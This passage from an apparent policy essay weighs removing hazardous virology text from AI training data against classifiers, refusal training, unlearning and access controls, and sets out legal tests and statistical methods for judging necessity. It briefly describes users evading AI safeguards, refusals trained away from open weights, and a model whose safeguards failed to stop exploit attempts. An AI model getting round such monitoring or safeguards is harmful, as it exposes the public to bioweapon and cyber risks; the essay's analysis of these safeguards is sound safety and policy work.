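A developer could also leave the sensitive papers out of every model's training data and keep them in a database that approved scientists could connect to a filtered model. The developer could update the database without retraining any model and withdraw a scientist's access at any time.

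This can work with open weights too, provided the data stay secure. Scientists could run a downloaded model inside the kind of secure research environment that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Securing the data would achieve much less for published papers, which an attacker can find elsewhere.

Any arrangement that limits access to approved users depends on deciding whom to approve. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in the company's published case studies were working scientists who had evaded controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic could not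 tell whether they intended harm. They might have passed a check of professional credentials, so a developer would also need to monitor the users it approves.

### Is filtering redundant?

Some critics conclude that developers of closed models do not need to filter at all. Even if a filter removed every hazardous fact and did no other damage, a model that can search the web could look those facts up and reason about them. To prevent this, the developer has to monitor what the model reads and writes, or train it not to help. A safeguard that catches the model using a dangerous paper it has just found should also catch it using one it remembers. The filter would then add no protection, and any loss to science from filtering would be unnecessary.

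Developers already do some of this monitoring. Anthropic says that the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its stored memory of earlier conversations.

Monitoring makes filtering redundant only if it is nearly perfect. Suppose that 5 percent of attackers get past the monitoring, and that a filtered model could still help half of them by finding the missing material. The filter would then cut successful attacks from 5 to 2.5 percent. These figures are invented, and the share of those attackers the model could still help could be much closer to 100 percent if the material is easy to find. But the filter is redundant only if it makes no difference to the attackers monitoring misses. This is why security engineers use several layers of defence, and *Beyond Data Filtering* presents removing knowledge as one of them.

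Looking something up also gives a monitor more to detect. In an online discussion of GRAM by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. Someone replied that the developer of a closed model could flag the virology papers a user was feeding it before it produced any dangerous instructions. The attacker would also have to pay for the model to read millions of tokens that an unfiltered model would already have learned from.

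The argument for a milder measure is weakest for weights that someone has stolen or the developer has published, since nobody monitors how people use them. An attacker could still connect a filtered open-weight model to a search engine, so the filter would help mainly where the missing material is hard to find. The material might be scattered across many papers, it might have disappeared from the web since the model was trained, or a novice might not know what to search for.

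Monitoring is usually milder than removal, as the critics assume, because a developer can correct a classifier in days and exempt approved users. But a classifier that blocks most biology questions may harm science more than a filter that removes a few thousand papers from the training data, so anyone applying the test has to compare the specific filter and classifier being considered.

For a closed model with good classifiers and a workable way to approve specialists, removing a whole field such as virology is hard to defend on the moderate reading of necessity. A narrow filter might still be justified as an extra layer for material that few legitimate users need. Open weights change the comparison, because only measures that keep the knowledge out of the published files still offer much protection. Even these lose some of their effect, since users can retrain the model and search for missing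 material without being monitored:

| Measure | Closed weights | Open weights | Equally effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, for comparison | Useful extra layer | Useful where the missing text is hard to find | Nearly |
| Refusal training | Stops casual misuse | Users can train it away | No |
| Classifiers | Strong, with some gaps | Users can leave them out | No |
| Unlearning | Some protection | Short retraining restores the knowledge | No |
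| Token Inoculation | Promising in early tests | Users control the marker | No |
| Removable modules | Close to filtering in small models | Close to filtering if the developer deletes the modules first | Nearly |
| Separate general model | Same as filtering | Same as filtering | Nearly |
| Restricted database with a filtered model | Depends on the approval process | Also depends on keeping the data secret | Nearly, for unpublished data |

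## Should inclusion or removal have to be justified, and could the law require it?

There is little evidence on most safeguards or on what research would lose. The result of a necessity test therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of justification (the duty to give reasons and evidence), because that side loses if it cannot meet the burden.

Suppose a developer has collected a few thousand papers on how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. A rule modelled on data protection law would exclude the papers unless the developer could show that it needed them, whereas one modelled on constitutional review would keep them in unless someone could show that removing them was necessary.

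The table shows how often the two rules conflict if the side with the burden must convince a reviewer to a confidence of 75 percent:

| Reviewer's confidence that removal is right | Inclusion needs a reason | Removal needs a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Include | Include |
| 40% | Remove | Include |
| 60% | Remove | Include |
| 90% | Remove | Remove |

The rules lead to opposite results whenever the reviewer's confidence is between 25 and 75 percent, which probably covers most real disputes about training data. A stricter standard of proof widens this range. In the Hutterite case, Alberta had the burden of justification but could meet it with a reasoned explanation of how fraud might happen. A developer held to that standard could keep many filters that it could not defend if it had to prove their benefits.

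A US review of open-weight models shows how a default can decide the outcome. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict the publication of model weights. NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions were justified, or whether they ever would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, and developers remained free to publish. If US law had required developers to justify publication in advance, the same finding would have prevented them from publishing.

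Decision theory offers a way to choose between the defaults. Let *q* be the probability that removal is right, *C*<sub>in</sub> the cost of wrongly including the papers and *C*<sub>out</sub> the cost of wrongly removing them. Removal is the better bet when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{out}}}{C_{\text{out}} + C_{\text{in}}}$$

If wrongly including the papers would be as bad as wrongly removing them, the developer should remove them when *q* is above 50 percent. If wrongly including them would be nine times as bad, it should remove them when *q* is above 10 percent. Much of the argument about the burden is therefore about which mistake would be worse.

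### Why inclusion might need a reason

A developer that wrongly leaves papers out of an open-weight model's training data can usually correct the mistake, but one that wrongly includes them can't, because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

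Evidence of danger may also come too late. NTIA warned that because researchers mostly study released models, they might find proof of a risk only after the model that posed it was public. NTIA's own findings were soon out of date. In July 2024, it wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Ten months later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave novices significant help.

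According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Such an attack may still be unlikely, but an epidemic would do so much harm that even a small chance of one could outweigh a modest but certain loss to research.

The developer is also the only party that knows what is in its training data. A critic who had to justify removing the papers would first need to find out that they were there, and developers disclose very little that would help.

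Taken too far, this reasoning would exclude most of science. A cell biology textbook has some tiny chance of helping an attacker, and few textbooks are useful enough to outweigh a tiny chance multiplied by millions of deaths. A developer would have to require justification only for text with a specific, plausible route to serious harm. The argument from permanence is also much weaker for closed models.

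### Why removal might need a reason

People who lose something when a developer removes data usually don't know it. If a model gives a hepatitis researcher a vague answer, she can't tell whether the developer filtered out the relevant papers or the model is weak on the subject. She has no reason to complain, so the loss goes unrecorded unless someone has a duty to look for it. A rule that required proof of need would favour established uses over basic research in particular, because scientists often cannot say in advance what basic research will be useful for.

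NTIA points out that computer security defenders have to imitate attackers realistically to test their own systems, so they need lawful access to models with similar skills.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that open-weight models provide balance, and that their hacking skills have so far accelerated existing trends rather than caused a disaster. His main example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained for security work and released in August 2026. In its research on such models, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, though an attacker would still have had to get people to visit the page. Lambert was writing after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, and he admitted that he was nervous about his view. Two or three months without a disaster is fairly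 good evidence about common attacks but weak evidence about rare ones.

Exclusions can also spread. A developer with a filter for pathogens can retrain the classifier to remove almost any subject, and a government can ask it to. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard for chatbots offered to the public, developers should not collect training text from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. The listed harms include inciting people to subvert the state. The standard shows that filtering training data can serve political censorship, though it doesn't prove a slippery slope, because China did not start with pathogens. A rule that never requires a reason for removal would do nothing to prevent such censorship.

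Finally, if developers remove hazardous knowledge from public models but keep it in private ones, a few companies will decide which scientists and security teams can use it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Requiring companies to justify removal would help only partly, since a company could keep the knowledge in its model and still choose who gets access.

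### Dividing the burden

The case for making developers justify inclusion is strongest for a small body of hazardous text in an open-weight model, because release is permanent and the harm could be catastrophic. Developers have more reason to justify removal when they exclude a broad subject from a model they could control in other ways, since the losses may be hidden and the exclusions may spread. A single default for all training data would therefore often put the burden of justification on the wrong side.

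American employment law divides the burden of proof in a way that developers could borrow. People who claim that a hiring test disproportionately excludes women, for instance, must first show that it does. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". Even if the employer shows this, the challengers can still win by identifying an equally useful test that excludes fewer women and that the employer refuses to adopt.

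A rule could require anyone who proposes removing text from training data to first describe, step by step, how it could lead to serious harm. The developer would keep the text unless they could do this. If they did, and the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the developer would have to explain which of the model's functions depend on the text and why a safer selection would not be enough. For a closed model, those proposing removal would also have to explain why access controls were not enough. Some guesswork would remain, but the rule would stop a developer from excluding a field on a vague suspicion, or from publishing dangerous knowledge because nobody had proved it dangerous.

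### Marginal risk

Some developers and officials ask only about marginal risk, not need. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and sources already make possible. In its 2024 report, NTIA counted a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines and smaller models, and beyond what open-weight models already in circulation made possible. NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

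If a dangerous method is already in every university library and six open-weight models, removing it from a seventh model's training data hinders science somewhat and protects almost nobody. Under proportionality review, that removal is barely suitable. But NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

Moonshot applied a version of this standard when it aimed not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with its open weights. Maier reports that the company defended releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by arguing that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that such capabilities should spread gradually.

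A delay could give defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get a similar model without restrictions. Whether three months is long enough depends on how quickly organizations can fix their software. Closed models also usually have classifiers and account monitoring around them, so an open-weight model can be less capable and still add risk. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, is an example. An evaluation by the British and American governments, published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

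The answer also depends on the baseline. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro added nothing compared with DeepSeek's open-weight model, but a great deal compared with K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Both comparisons are accurate, and a developer is free to publish whichever it prefers.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, as long as developers express the increase in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. Google DeepMind's safety framework could permit this, because it allows the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it justifies a deployment, according to *Evaluating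 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The main objection to the standard is that small increments add up. Suppose that each new open-weight model may be up to 10 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the initial level of risk, the level after *n* such releases could be

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n$$

After ten releases, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high, although no single developer had added much. These figures are invented, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that comparisons with existing models could easily allow exponential growth in total risk, and calls this a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases in particular. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises across the industry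 without anyone detecting it. Companies make this harder to notice by using different baselines, including earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models.

A baseline that doesn't change with each model release would remove most of the problem. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers, comes close. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information in a model's output that the public can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a library book as an existing source, but not a rival's model. The exception covers only information, so it does not apply when a model gives expert guidance through each step of a project.

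Marginal risk helps estimate how much a filter would achieve, but it can't replace a necessity test because it doesn't show whether anyone needs the knowledge. Under a marginal-risk test, a developer could add a little danger for no benefit and pass, while a model that greatly helped vaccine research might fail because it was the first of its kind.

### When a government gives the order

A company that leaves virology out of its own training data doesn't restrict anyone's legal rights, because freedom of expression mainly protects people against the state. The EU Charter, for example, binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law, but not AI developers. The company can choose to require a justification for including a subject or for removing it, or it can remove a subject without giving reasons.

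A government that ordered the same removal would have to justify it. Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities, so both users and the developer could invoke it. Under Article 13, "scientific research shall be free of constraint". A law can limit either right only if it meets the conditions in Article 52(1), including necessity and proportionality. The state would therefore bear the burden of justification even if the law required developers to justify inclusion, because that requirement would itself restrict these rights.

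The state would not need proof of harm. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed, although scientists had not established that this made human infections harder to treat. The court held that regulators could act before the evidence was complete, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. That ban affected commercial interests, however, and judges might well expect better evidence for a measure that limits what scientists can learn.

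In the United States, a law requiring developers to justify their choice of training data would first raise the question of whether that choice counts as speech under the First Amendment. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards. A developer could argue that it does the same when it selects text to train a model.

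The comparison is imperfect because people see a platform's selection of posts, whereas almost nobody reads a model's training data, and the model's answers are not a compilation of it. The majority in *Moody* left open whether its reasoning applied to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a platform necessarily makes an expressive choice when it leaves content decisions to an AI tool. Lower courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

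If choosing the data is speech, an order to remove text about particular subjects is a content-based restriction, and courts would normally apply strict scrutiny. The government might reply that it was regulating what a model can do rather than what anyone may say. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned software for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court treated computer code as speech, but it applied a less demanding test because the restriction was aimed at what the software did. That test does not require the least restrictive means, and the court upheld the restriction.

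If strict scrutiny did apply, the government would find it very hard to satisfy for closed models with good classifiers, just as it did for websites when parents could install filters. It would be easier to satisfy for open-weight models, because few milder safeguards survive once the weights are released. An order to exclude papers from training would restrict readers much less than the injunction against *The Progressive* did, since the papers would stay in print.

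A national security justification might also help the government. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on peaceful subjects. It did not require the government to prove every link between the advice and later violence. But the ban applied only to work with or for those groups and left everyone free to speak independently. A rule on training data would affect every user of a model, nearly all of whom have no connection to terrorism.

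Officials can't avoid these limits by using informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a government official may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. New York's financial regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun rights group. If officials threatened to delay a model's release unless its developer dropped a subject from the training data, the developer's decision would no longer be purely private. A request without a threat would be lawful, but it is often unclear whether a request carries a threat.

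### What current rules require

None of the main AI rules in the EU, the United States or China requires a developer to show that a model needs the hazardous text it is trained on. They also do not require a developer that removes such text to show that a milder measure would have been inadequate. The GDPR has a necessity test, but it covers only personal data. Several of the other rules affect training data in narrower ways.

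The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 controlled who could use two finished models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The models became available again on 1 July.

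In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on export controls, Congress declared that the government should use such controls "only to the extent necessary" for certain security and foreign policy aims. But this is a statement of general policy, and the same act exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Testing a finished model can reveal dangerous capabilities, but neither the act nor the order regulates what a model is trained on.

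China's draft export controls would give developers that want to sell model technology abroad a strong reason to leave some data out of training. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft, published in October, would add 40 technologies to the country's control list, 23 of them related to AI. It would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". The aim is to keep national secrets in China rather than dangerous knowledge out of models, since a Chinese developer could still train on the data and use the model at home.

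Other parts of the draft concern what the technology can do. AsiaOne reports that China would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft sorts technology into prohibited and restricted categories, much as American law does with nuclear information. China's existing standard for chatbots controls training text more directly, but its 5 percent limit depends on how much forbidden content a source contains, regardless of whether the source is useful to a model.

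California relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon. If a developer included data filtering in its framework, the state could penalize it for not filtering as promised. But the developer could instead rely entirely on classifiers and never mention training data. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a general summary of their training data, but not to justify their choices.

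The EU AI Act goes further into how developers select data. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of where their training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it, and must publish a summary of the content they used. For models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves the choice of safeguards largely to developers.

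The accompanying code of practice is voluntary and sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code agree to use "appropriate" safeguards that can withstand attempts to get around them, given how they plan to release the model. The chapter's examples include filtering training data, monitoring and refusal training, but it mentions filtering as a way to prevent undesirable tendencies in a model, not to remove dangerous knowledge.

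The code partly supports both defaults. Its introductory principles endorse precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, which favours making developers justify risks. They also encourage targeted methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which favours narrow filters over broad ones. A developer may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification. The burden of justification therefore falls on the developer, but it applies to releasing the model as a whole.

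The code also has a marginal-risk rule. Developers do not have to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption will cover more models each time someone releases a stronger downloadable model.

A developer that signs the code must also describe its training data to the AI Office in general terms, and explain how its safeguards meet the code's standard and where they fall short. It has to report a filter that removes virology, but it doesn't have to explain a decision to train on everything. The AI Office could correct much of this imbalance by asking developers, for the most hazardous subjects only, what they considered removing and why they did or didn't remove it.

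## How would the test be carried out on a real body of data?

A regulator that asked a developer why it kept or removed a subject would need some way to check the answer. The developer can make its answer checkable by putting every body of data that worries it through the same six steps:

1. Name the purposes. The developer lists what the model should do and for whom, such as helping hospital virologists interpret test results, and chooses a way to measure each one.
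2. Define the hazard. It describes step by step how the data could lead to serious harm, and says exactly which data it means.
3. Check that removal reduces the hazard, by comparing models trained with and without the data.
4. Look for substitutes. Safer data might serve the same purposes, or a safeguard on the finished model might make removal unnecessary.
5. Weigh what remains. If the data are both useful and dangerous and nothing milder is good enough, the developer compares what users would lose with the harm that removal would prevent.
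6. Record the decision, the evidence for it and a date for looking at it again.

Many disputes should end before the fifth step. A developer that can't describe a route to harm keeps the data, and one that finds an adequate safer version uses that instead.

### When are data necessary?

The fourth step needs a definition that people can test. A workable one is that data are necessary for a purpose if removing them lowers measured performance by more than a set tolerance, and no safer substitute restores it. Let *T* be the full training set, *D* the data in question, *D′* a safer substitute, and *S* the model's score on the purpose after training. With a tolerance of τ, the data are necessary if

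$$S(T) - S(T \setminus D) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad S(T) - S\big((T \setminus D) \cup D'\big) > \tau \ \text{ for every } D'$$

Suppose a model scores 80 on questions from liver clinics, but 71 if the developer leaves a set of hepatitis papers out of its training data. The 9-point loss exceeds the tolerance of 3 points, so the papers pass the first half of the test. The developer then trains a model on textbooks and review articles in place of the papers, and it scores 78. The loss is now 2 points, which is within the tolerance, so the papers are useful but not necessary. Nobody can try every possible substitute, so in practice the developer has to try every one that reviewers and affected scientists propose.

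The score should come from the people who depend on the subject, because an average over all users would hide their loss. How large a loss they should have to accept is a value judgment. But chance sets a lower limit on any tolerance that a developer can enforce. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 different datasets and repeated their largest runs three times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most tests. If a developer trains *n* models with the data and *n* without, the standard error of the difference is

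$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With three models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so chance alone could produce a difference of 3 points. To detect a difference of 1 point with the usual confidence, the developer would need about 32 models of each kind. The developer therefore can't reliably apply a one-point tolerance unless it repeats its runs many times or finds a less noisy measure. If the evidence doesn't establish whether the loss exceeds the tolerance, the outcome depends on who has the burden of justification.

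### Small models as a test of need

Training a frontier model twice for each suspect subject would cost far too much. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier companies routinely choose between datasets by training small "proxy models" on each. A developer can test necessity the same way, and can afford models large enough to be informative. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 processors for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and their computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

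Small models are often a good guide to how training data will affect larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten different selections of data. Models with 57 million parameters used 1/175 of the computing power of models with 760 million, but the same selections generally helped or hurt both. On some tests, this was true even when the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, which used 1/370 of the computing power, were less reliable. They were poor predictors on two of the six tests, including TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, so models that small may be a poor guide to whether a larger model needs particular facts about viruses.

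Magnusson and colleagues found that models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets for a billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which reanalysed their results, explains why this success rate guarantees little about the size of the mistakes. A ranking that put the worst of the 25 datasets first and the rest in the correct order would get only 24 of the 300 possible pairs wrong, so it would be right 92 percent of the time. But a developer who chose the top-ranked dataset would lose 7.6 points, the whole gap between the best dataset and the worst. A developer with a one-point tolerance has to know how large its mistakes could be as well as how often it makes them.

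The training settings can also decide the result. Wang and colleagues compared a web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. The original produced the better model at one common learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move after each batch), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. An unscrupulous developer could therefore try several settings and report the one that made a dataset look dispensable. As an inexpensive remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from small models trained this way had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned billion-parameter models.

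These studies mostly compared whole datasets, whereas a necessity test may concern a few thousand papers among hundreds of millions of documents. The effect would be much smaller and would appear mainly on specialist questions, which small models can hardly answer. When Rathi and Radford gave medical exams to models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, even the models trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the results to show whether filtering had worked. It helps to record how much probability a model assigns to the right answer, instead of counting right answers. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which dataset would be better for a larger model more than 80 percent of the time on several tests, using 0.01 percent of the larger model's computing power.

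A small model can still understate the effect of filtering. In the experiments on medical text and viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. A small model may show no loss because it would never have learned the subject, while a frontier model would have learned it well. For the same reason, a small model would understate the danger of the data. A developer should therefore train models of several sizes and not treat "no difference" at the smallest size as evidence.

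### Extrapolating to the full size

With results from several sizes, a developer can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the computing power used to train it. A common form is

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

where *C* is the computing power, *E* is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and *A* and α come from fitting the curve to the small models. The developer would fit one curve to the models trained with the data and another to those trained without, then compare the two at the size it plans to build.

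This has not worked better than comparing models of a single size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating, and none chose datasets more accurately for the same amount of computing. One reason is that small errors grow. If a developer extrapolates over a 10,000-fold increase in computing power and its value for α is wrong by 0.005, its estimate of the part of the model's error that training can reduce will be off by almost 5 percent. Removing a few thousand papers would probably change the model's overall error by much less.

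Scores on particular tests are even harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that 28 of 46 tests did not follow a regular trend. On some of these, larger models did worse, and on others the score stayed near chance and then jumped.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are somewhat more optimistic. They found reliable trends in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after trying about 256 combinations of training settings; 16 were too few. They recommend small experiments for understanding how a model changes with size, but warn against relying on exact extrapolations. They also say that research on data probably needs different techniques from research on model design.

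A developer can use the curves to see whether the gap is widening, then confirm the answer on the largest pair of models it can afford. It should not present an extrapolated score as proof that a loss will stay within tolerance.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Data attribution starts from a finished model and estimates which training documents contributed to a given answer. It could spare a developer many training runs. The most studied method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a question would change if the developer had trained it without a given document. In simplified form, the influence of a document *z* on a question *q* is

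$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

Each ∇*L* is a gradient, a list showing how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error on that text. *H* describes how the error curves as the weights change. The influence is large if learning from the document moves the weights in a direction that also helps with the question. Computing *H* exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

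Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked three of these approximations against actual retraining. They trained a second model without any of the sentences that had a certain grammatical feature or supported a certain fact, to confirm that the ability had come from those sentences. They then checked whether the influence scores pointed to the same sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature or the fact. They also cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another study they cite, an ordinary keyword search was better than influence scores at finding documents that state a given fact.

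Attribution is particularly risky for judging groups of documents, which a necessity test has to do. The usual method adds up the influence of each document. Suppose that ten papers describe the same laboratory technique. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the other nine remain, so the ten effects add up to almost zero, even though removing all ten could take the technique out of the model entirely. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by adding a term for each pair of documents with similar effects. Their estimates were much closer to the results of retraining, but they tested this on small classification models, none of them a language model.

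Attribution may be more useful for finding what a filter has missed. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text about a subject, but some text on other subjects may also improve the unwanted ability. A developer could run attribution on a model's answers to hazardous questions and look for influential documents that its filter let through.

A developer should then check the attribution results by comparing models trained with and without the data in question. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) considers explanation the distinctive use of attribution, and warns that the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. Confirming an attribution takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 processor-hours to check its attributions by retraining.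 Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, so a developer should name its method before it sees any results.

### What a filter removes when hazards are rare

A developer that has decided to remove a body of data still has to find it. Even a very accurate filter can make a huge number of mistakes when the target data is rare.

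A training collection has one billion documents, and 0.1 percent of them, or one million, are hazardous. A filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It therefore removes 950,000 hazardous documents and about 50 million harmless ones:

$$\frac{950{,}000}{950{,}000 + 49{,}950{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

Fewer than one in fifty of the removed documents are hazardous, although the filter is right about 95 percent of all documents.

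A second classifier that reads only the flagged documents can rescue most of the harmless ones. Suppose that it also recognizes 95 percent of the hazardous documents it sees. If it wrongly confirms only 5 percent of the harmless ones, the share of removals that are hazardous rises to about a quarter. That figure is probably too hopeful, because the harmless documents that fooled the first filter are the ones most likely to fool another. The last row of the table assumes that the second classifier wrongly confirms 20 percent of them:

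| Filter | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 950,000 | 49,950,000 | 1.9% |
| With second classifier, 5% wrongly confirmed | 902,500 | 2,497,500 | 26.5% |
| With second classifier, 20% wrongly confirmed | 902,500 | 9,990,000 | 8.3% |

The second classifier also releases 47,500 hazardous documents that the first filter had caught, which nearly doubles the number that reach the model, from 50,000 to 97,500. A developer worried about a catastrophe might use the first filter alone and accept the extra false alarms, while one worried about science would not.

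The same arithmetic applies to real filters. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, 44 percent of the documents that their word list flagged were on biothreat topics, but such documents made up more than a third of the test set and must be far rarer on the web. In the real pretraining collection of about 410 million documents, the list flagged roughly 34.5 million. If 0.1 percent of the collection were on biothreat topics, as in the invented example, almost 99 percent of the flagged documents would be false alarms. The actual figure is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real collection, as labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

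The total number of false alarms matters less than where they fall. Losing 50 million web pages at random from a billion would hardly affect a model. But a filter for dangerous virology makes many of its mistakes on harmless virology, and losing a few hundred thousand of those pages could remove most of what the model would have learned about the subject. A developer should report the error rate separately for neighbouring fields.

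It should also explain its threshold. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by comparing the scores of models trained at several thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at a level that removed about 5 percent of the mid-training documents. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a necessity test would require Chen and colleagues' approach, because a fixed percentage isn't based on what users lose or how much safer they become.

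### Methods for making pathogens more dangerous

The procedure is easiest to apply to papers that explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible, more lethal or more resistant to treatment. Few people need a general assistant to know these methods. Their main legitimate uses are watching for dangerous changes in natural viruses and preparing vaccines against them. The route to harm is also specific. A model could explain a published method to someone who could not follow the paper, then help them when an experiment failed.

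The experiments with biothreat text suggest that removing text about such methods would reduce what a model knows about them, although the experiments covered only less dangerous knowledge. For surveillance, a health agency needs to know which mutations to look for, and much less often how a laboratory produced them. A developer could therefore train on versions of the papers that keep the conclusions but omit the methods, much as US advisers first proposed for the bird flu papers in 2011. Token-level filtering might produce such versions automatically if specialists labelled enough examples. If small models trained on these versions answered surveillance questions within the tolerance, the methods would not be necessary for that purpose.

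Some vaccine researchers would still need the full papers, which a developer with closed weights could supply through a restricted database. If the weights are open, removing the papers from the training data is the main protection left, though it is a weak one for published papers.

### General virology

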